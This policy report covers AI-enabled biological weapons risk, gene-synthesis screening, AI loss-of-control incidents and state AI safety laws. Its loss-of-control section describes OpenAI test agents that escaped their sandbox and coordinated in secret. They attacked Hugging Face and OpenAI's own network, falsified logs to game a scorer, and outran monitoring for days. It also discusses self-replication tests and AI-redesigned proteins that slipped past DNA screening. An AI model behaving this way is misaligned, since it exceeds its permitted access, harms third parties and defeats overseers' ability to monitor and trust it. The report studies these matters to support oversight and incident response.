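A company has trouble testing whether its model would help build a weapon, because its staff mostly don't know where real weapons programmes fail. Governments know this, but much of their knowledge is secret. In a classified test, officials with security clearance use this knowledge to write questions for the model. They run the test on a secure system, because the questions alone could reveal which steps are difficult. Specialists then judge whether the answers would save an attacker time or correct a mistake. The company receives a conclusion or a list of warning signs, without the secret information behind it.

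In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, used this arrangement to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the list to train the classifier. In early tests, the classifier was 96% accurate.

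CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain are the main testers for biological and chemical risks. Developers take part voluntarily in both countries. Rival companies and independent scientists can't check classified findings, which limits what can be settled in public through testing. Steph Guerra, who built up the American testing capacity, now argues in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) for several layers of defence, because she thinks no single test or filter will be enough.

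Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The companies could contribute twice as much as the government, so the lab's independence deserves scrutiny if it is to judge their models.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

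The classifiers that block cyberattack requests also block requests about weapons, and they have the same weaknesses. For example, they block some honest users, such as vaccine researchers, who may ask about the same virus a terrorist would.

A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models behind the 16 viruses, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models kept their other abilities, and extensive retraining on the missing subject restored little of the lost knowledge. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the conversation. Filtering therefore works better against a novice, who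 doesn't have the missing material, than against a team of experts who can supply it.

Governments could also control access to the riskiest biological data before it is used to train AI models. In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that pathogen datasets be graded by risk, with restrictions on only a small fraction of them. Such limits can hinder useful research, because the data used to train a model to recognize what makes a virus dangerous can also help it design a vaccine.

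US policy has not gone that far. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two bills, introduced in September 2026, that would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect genetic databases from intruders. The bills would not limit what developers may train on. A federal policy of July 2026 prohibits seven categories of dangerous experiments on pathogens. The policy permits research done only on a computer unless an "entity of concern" takes part, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

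### How gene-synthesis screening works

Even with a model's help, someone trying to make a biological weapon may still need physical DNA. Laboratories rarely make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send the sequence as a string of letters to a company, which builds the molecule and mails it. RAND calls this the stage at which digital designs become physical material, which makes it a natural place for a check.

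Suppose a university team developing a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of sequences from pathogens and toxins, and flags a match. Many legitimate projects use such genes, so an employee checks that the team exists, that it works on this virus and that the delivery address belongs to the university, and then approves the order. If the same order came from a new customer at a private address who could not explain its purpose, the supplier would refuse it and report it to the authorities. It would also keep a record so that investigators could trace earlier purchases after an incident.

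The screening software needs constant maintenance. A study in *Science* in October 2025 showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software, though it did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful. Because the researchers wanted the flaw repaired, the screening companies were able to issue fixes before the study appeared.

### Which screening rules are binding

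US guidance on screening nucleic acid synthesis was voluntary from 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research money in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

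Under the policy described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

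| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from | Binding in stages, in full from October 2027 |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Gene-synthesis companies | Not law as of mid-November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
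| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and of benchtop machines | Proposed in December 2025 |

The American policy leaves a large gap because companies and individuals who take no federal funds can still buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen nothing. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also objects that a buyer could spread purchases among several suppliers, none of which would see the full set (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, so the many already in laboratories remain open to misuse. NIST has to write the standards and test the software on a tight schedule, without guaranteed funding.

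Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists some supporters of such a law, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support means more because the work would fall on their industry. Careful firms currently compete against firms that save money by not screening, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage.

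Industry support also brings a danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the main challenges, along with deadlock in Congress. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for a merged bill in the next one.

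The European Commission describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the Commission's proposed Biotech Act would replace them with common duties to screen and report, and would create an advisory group to monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the text before it becomes law.

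### If a model leaks, or a supplier abroad stays out

Controls on models and controls on materials fail in different circumstances. If someone steals or publishes a model's weights, account checks and refusals soon stop working. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model's training gives protection for longer. Controls on materials, such as DNA screening, guards on enriched uranium and licences for radioactive sources, are unaffected.

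Screening fails when a supplier does not take part. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and a customer refused by an American firm can try one in a country with weaker rules. RAND expects such customers to reward the suppliers that check least, which discourages others from screening. Each supplier pays for its own screening, while the benefit goes to society. Border inspection is a poor substitute because US agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports.

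The size of the American market may do more than diplomacy to spread screening abroad. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers will adopt screening if they need it to sell to American laboratories. But a foreign supplier that sells only in its home market can ignore the requirement.

Some ways of making a weapon also don't involve DNA suppliers. Gronvall notes that scientists can modify organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA, and a laboratory employee may already have access to a pathogen, as the FBI believed the anthrax sender did. Screening DNA orders doesn't prevent chemical weapons either. Model refusals and filtered training data are still worth having for these cases, but they protect only as long as careful developers control the most capable models.

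If a government has to choose what to legislate first, universal screening has the stronger case. It works whichever AI model someone uses, including future ones, and the burden falls on one small industry that has largely asked for screening to be required.

### Limiting the damage of an attack

Defences against disease work regardless of who supplied the pathogen or whether AI was involved. One defence is surveillance, such as testing sewage and samples from travellers for unusual genetic material, which can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. Another is medical countermeasures, such as the preventive antibiotics that 32,000 people took after the anthrax letters. That response was possible because doctors already had an effective drug and anthrax does not normally spread between people.

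A new, contagious pathogen would be much harder to contain. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to cut this to 100 days. The plan requires prototype vaccines and spare factory capacity before anyone knows what the threat will be. AI could shorten the design stage, though clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

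Gronvall treats DNA screening as one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparations. These programmes are expensive, and governments tend to cut them when no outbreak is in the news. But natural epidemics and laboratory accidents will happen even if AI gives terrorists very little help, so the spending would not be wasted.

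## What can a government do about AI that acts or copies itself outside human control?

Governments planning for an AI system escaping human control have one well-documented serious incident and a set of laboratory tests to work from, and experts disagree about what either implies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of test problems. It intended each agent to have no access to the internet or to the other agents. It left off many of the safeguards used in its public products to measure what the models could do.

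Some of the problems may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such problems found a way to leave each other messages on a shared system, and then a way onto the internet. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to study what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board between July 8 and 13. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11.

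Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern in those alerts revealed the intrusion. The company shut the intruders out, reported the attack to law enforcement and went public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and access keys, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

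OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then the agents were also moving through OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI staff began investigating after a security alert on July 19. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, they traced the attack to their own agents, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

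Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how much the agents were communicating, so they rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it refined that monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

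According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any problem, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their logs and reject answers they had not earned. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the logs the investigators examined, all on a small scale. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over running unauthorised code, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO".

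The incident is strong evidence that agents can work together to get past the barriers around them and harm another company for days without their developer noticing. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems try to escape human control, because these agents were trying to pass a test and most of the activity died down when their runs ended. OpenAI's account describes stolen keys and data but no copying of model weights, and the company could stop the tests once it understood what was happening.

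### Can AI systems copy themselves?

To replicate without help, an AI system has to obtain its own weights, find computers that can run them, start the copy and keep it running. Each step takes time and leaves traces. For example, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 500 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over an hour, or more than four and a half days if the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed. The copy would then need several linked AI chips, because a single chip rarely has enough memory.

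Britain's AISI tests the steps of self-replication separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute said models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the gains appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

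The latest of those results are from the third quarter of 2025. The July incident is relevant to the step that AISI found hardest, since the agents got into other companies' machines and kept their access for days. But running commands on a web server is much easier than running a frontier model on it, and most of the machines an intruder could reach lack suitable chips. Smaller models could run on many more machines.

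### How good the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape and resist correction, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had a result that would hold outside the laboratory.

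They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They judged autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. No study scored well on whether its result would hold in the real world. AISI's 60% is compatible with this judgement, since a high score on a simplified task may be a poor predictor of success on the open internet.

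The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about the models in the July incident. Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a responsible laboratory would not release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. The attack on Hugging Face accidentally provided some realistic evidence. It strengthens the evidence for reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward in a way its designers never intended. The review had only two studies of this. The attack adds less evidence about self-preservation, because the agents were trying to pass the test.

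Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough, or severe enough, to need preparation now. The dispute is about extreme cases. Milder incidents have already happened, and a government can prepare for more of them without resolving that dispute.

### Where the incident falls on the scale

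Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control (deviation, bounded and strict) by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic damage as a rough measure of both. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at the amount of damage that makes an event a national-level one in US government risk assessments. They treat all the boundaries as approximate.

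On this scale, the Hugging Face incident was a deviation. Neither company's account describes injuries or losses that would amount to a national emergency. Hugging Face regained control of its systems within days by closing the entry routes and rebuilding the affected machines, and OpenAI needed no help to stop its own tests. The incident also does not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

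The argument for a higher rating is that the agents could have done far more harm with the same skills if getting a better test score had required breaking into a hospital's systems. A scale based on actual harm gives a low rating to an incident that avoided serious harm only by luck. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead grades warning signs, on a scale that goes up to level 5. Its criteria for level 4 include evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The falsified logs and the break-in would arguably meet both, although the levels mostly describe systems in public use. Governments need both kinds of scale, because actual harm determines how much disruption a response can justify, while warning signs help officials decide whether to tighten the rules before something worse happens.

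### Detecting an incident

A year before the incident, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control and no agreed list of warning signs. They also warned that detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Both methods failed in the July 2026 incident. The agents escaped during pre-release tests, and OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' written reasoning for those tests.

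A government could therefore require developers to monitor the agents they use internally as closely as those they sell. OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule for itself, and now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and testing that involves tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could apply a similar rule to all developers and check that they follow it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing, so inspectors would also need records of the agents' actions.

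Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that third parties watch for unusual behaviour through the interfaces that AI companies offer the public, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's books. It accepts that outsiders would see only part of what happens, because most AI systems run on private infrastructure. Such monitoring would not have revealed an unreleased model in an internal test.

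### Raising the alarm

Once a developer knows about an incident, the law may require it to report it to the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. The European Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

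Such deadlines do little good if the developer hasn't noticed anything. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. An alert system should therefore also act on reports from victims. A company that finds traces of an unknown AI system on its servers could send them to a national contact point. Officials would pass the traces to every developer and cloud company with enough computing power to be running the system, and each would have to search its logs and answer within hours. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, so such a request might have led OpenAI to its own agents several days sooner.

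Officials also need to know when a report should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for that decision, and company safety frameworks disagreed on how to escalate a risk. Sensible triggers might include an agent running on computers that its operator doesn't control, or an intrusion that has spread to more than one organisation. Officials would soon learn to ignore the alarm if the thresholds were too low.

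### Who is in charge

At OpenAI, the people who had seen the warning signs were not sufficiently connected to the people who could have acted on them. The company has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent breaks into a power company, the cybersecurity agency, the police, the energy regulator or the AI safety institute could be responsible for responding, and each might wait for another to act.

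Chatham House recommends making the safety institutes the technical authorities in a crisis, because they already have testing agreements with developers. It also wants governments to write emergency powers in advance that would take effect under defined conditions. These would let officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to courts and strict transparency rules. The power to order a shutdown raises separate legal questions. An institute can assess whether an agent is likely to spread, but a minister or senior official still has to decide whether to disconnect a hospital's supplier to stop it.

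Exercises can expose gaps in such a plan before an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Developers and cloud companies should take part in exercises like this, since they would carry out most of the decisions.

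### Cutting off the computers

Private companies would do most of the containment. If an agent had used stolen card details to rent servers from three cloud providers, the authorities would send all three the account details and the technical traces. Each provider would save a copy of the machines as evidence, then suspend the accounts and cut the network connections. Network operators would block the remaining traffic, and the owners of any stolen keys would cancel them. The providers would have to act at the same moment, because any copy of the agent left running could move elsewhere.

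Before normal service resumes, investigators have to find and remove whatever remains. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats this as a separate step and warns that lifting containment too early means starting over. OpenAI's repair in July is a small-scale example. Staff blocked one route, removed exposed keys and rebuilt the shared system, which also erased the message board. The tests resumed with the same model, and by July 8 the agents had found another route and set up a new board.

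Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which systems interact in ways nobody planned, from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. He recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Because an adversarial system will adapt, he recommends responding to it with deliberate steps of increasing severity. He proposes three classes of response.

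| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic off-switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
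| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

The July incident had features of both types. Nobody had planned for the agents to cooperate, which makes it look like an accident, but they also found new routes after each repair. An automatic halt to all the test runs would probably still have been enough, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers.

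The measures in class 0 are cheap, and companies could adopt most of them now. Those in class 2 are much harder to justify. Gruetzemacher warns that cutting off electricity could affect life-support equipment and that losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains, so a false alarm could kill people. His framework doesn't cover how officials would detect an incident and verify that it is real, which they would need to do before deciding to shut down a power grid. Given how weak Uuk and colleagues find the evidence, governments can reasonably study such measures but should not give anyone standing permission to use them.

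### Recovery and investigation

After the attack, Hugging Face replaced its access keys and advised its users to replace theirs. Recovery would be harder for a hospital or a water company, which has to keep working while its computers are off. Paper procedures, spare equipment and backup power would help, and are also useful in an ordinary cyberattack or a storm. Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations also make containment more credible, because officials are more willing to order a disconnection if they know people can live with the consequences.

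An investigation then has to establish what happened, and after the July incident outsiders could do this only on OpenAI's terms. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 agent logs. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's response. On those questions the public has OpenAI's account, which the company says it checked with outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

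Wijk and colleagues also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigative body with legal powers would not need an invitation, and many countries already have one for aircraft accidents. An equivalent for AI could order a company to preserve its logs, question staff and publish its findings without the company's approval, while keeping dangerous technical details secret. It would need people who can analyse thousands of very long agent logs. Even METR and Redwood had to leave much of that reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

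### China's emergency system

China has brought AI into the system it uses for other disasters. According to Zhang and colleagues, its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as needing mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding.

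In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 applied these phases to generative AI services. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A separate, non-binding TC260 framework includes preventing loss of control as a principle.

This approach has the advantage of placing an AI emergency under an established system with defined responsibilities. However, Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. The response guidelines are also written for AI services, so they may not apply to a model that a company is still testing before release.

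Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for any model that crosses a danger threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have already published a voluntary version, in which "yellow lines" give early warning and "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. These proposals would strengthen the first two phases but would do less to help responders once an agent is running on several networks outside human control.

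### Copies abroad and on private computers

All of this is harder when the copies run in another country. A domestic cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes of a lawful request, but a foreign provider may need an order from its own courts, and its government may refuse to help or deny that there is a problem. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system in several countries requires either their cooperation or a violation of their sovereignty. Breaking into a foreign data centre to switch off an AI system could look like an attack on the host country.

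If someone runs a copy on their own computers, no provider has logs to search or an account to close, so the police would have to find the building and get a warrant. A copy could also lie dormant, using no computing power and sending nothing over the network, and start again after the search has ended. Open-weight models make investigation harder because anyone may lawfully hold the weights, so investigators who found such a model on a server couldn't assume that it had put itself there. Somani and colleagues point out that people can also use and modify these models with little oversight.

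The police have some experience with software that spreads in this way. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, and later used the network itself to remove the software from victims' machines. Emotet was active again by November. The operation shows that countries can act simultaneously, but also that the results may not last. Unlike Emotet, an AI system that had truly replicated might have no central servers to seize.

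Preparation is therefore most valuable before the weights leave the developer. Limits on outgoing traffic, alarms on large transfers and tighter control over who can access the weights work without foreign help. These measures protect only closed models at companies that apply them.

An escaped copy of a large model still needs a lot of specialised hardware, and relatively few companies rent that out. Governments could agree with those companies now on a contact who answers at any hour, a standard form for urgent requests and the evidence each side will accept. Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, citing the 2016 Kigali Amendment on greenhouse gases, which existed in draft years before countries were ready to sign it. It also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from allied safety institutes. Allies could set these up fairly easily, but the teams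 would have no authority in China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. Either government could at least warn the other through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

Some copies would probably survive any search, so the last defence is to limit what they can do. A power company can require a person to turn a physical key before certain equipment will operate, and a bank can delay unusual transfers until someone has confirmed them through another channel. These precautions work against copies in any country and against human criminals. They cost money and slow down legitimate work, so it makes sense to start with the systems whose failure would kill people. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to divert attention from dangers with stronger evidence. Precautions that also stop human criminals largely avoid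 that trade-off.

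## What must developers test, disclose and let outsiders check?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators in on its own terms, though no American law required it to. State and federal policy still relies mostly on developers to describe their own precautions, and the main dispute now is over who should check those descriptions and what powers they should have.

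### What each requirement adds

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the model for most American rules. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. In the plan, the developer must explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles models used inside the company. If a company promises in its plan that outside biologists will test each new model before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date, it breaks the law, but a competitor that never made the promise can legally skip the same test.

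California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The statute doesn't specify which tests to run or which results should stop a release. For models used internally, developers must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

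The company writes all these summaries and has an interest in making them reassuring. SB 53 does not require outside verification, in which someone with no stake in the launch repeats the tests or checks that staff followed the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to learn of violations from the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

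Officials learn from incident reports what the tests missed. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

Whistleblowers can report incidents that a company conceals or fails to recognise. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the authorities or managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains servers might be the first to notice an AI agent escaping, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal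 conduct but not reports of danger where no law is broken.

Penalties are meant to give companies a reason to comply. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour, so bad publicity and lawsuits from victims are probably stronger deterrents.

### How the laws in force compare

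New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties as SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and adds a register of developers. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement names three people officials can contact and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more. The developers share the cost of the state office that administers the act, so the office's budget doesn't depend on pleasing any one of them. However, the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

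Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees these three states' measures, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks (*Toward a Federal Framework*).

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold. The Code of Practice adds testing by independent outsiders, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider has looked for qualified testers and found none. The second exception could become important because few organisations can do this work.

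Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and impose fines. None of the California statutes gives an agency a comparable right to test a model. EU whistleblower protection has also covered violations of the AI Act since that date. A company may refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the act. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

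| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, summarise tests, report incidents | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Register and meet independence rules | January 1, 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
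| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state credential | Show expertise and independence, report annually | State to publish criteria by May 1, 2027 | Loss of the credential |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Incidents: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

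For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, which is large enough to influence its choice of launch date.

### Is SB 53 producing useful evidence?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, studied SB 53's first year in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that if legislators act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring companies to generate evidence that later laws can use. It lets companies design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise, and it relies on government to verify their claims.

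The statute's text supports the first half of that description better than the second. Officials receive reports and can sue over false statements, but the statute gives them no power to inspect a laboratory or run a test themselves. The Carnegie group also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

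The act leaves open several details that will affect how useful it is. One is how specific a safety plan has to be. An auditor could not show a violation if the plan says that the company "monitors agents appropriately", but could check the logs if it says that staff must pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert. Another is how officials sort incoming reports, since an office flooded with reports of minor faults could miss an early warning.

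### California's new rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Neither obliges a developer to have an audit.

California's AB 1405 sets the minimum standard for independent AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may assess a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or take an assignment if a financial or personal interest would likely impair their objectivity. No one who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months may work on the audit. The auditor's report must state its results and limitations, and the auditor must keep it for ten years.

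SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state can suspend an organisation for conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. Newsom's September executive order moved the deadline for the designation criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027.

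Companies have one legal reason to buy an audit voluntarily. If someone later sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company that wants this protection with little effort will look for a lenient auditor, so the rigor of audits will depend on how strict the state's criteria are. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework", but the two laws still let companies assess themselves if they prefer not to hire an auditor.

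### What voluntary testing can and cannot do

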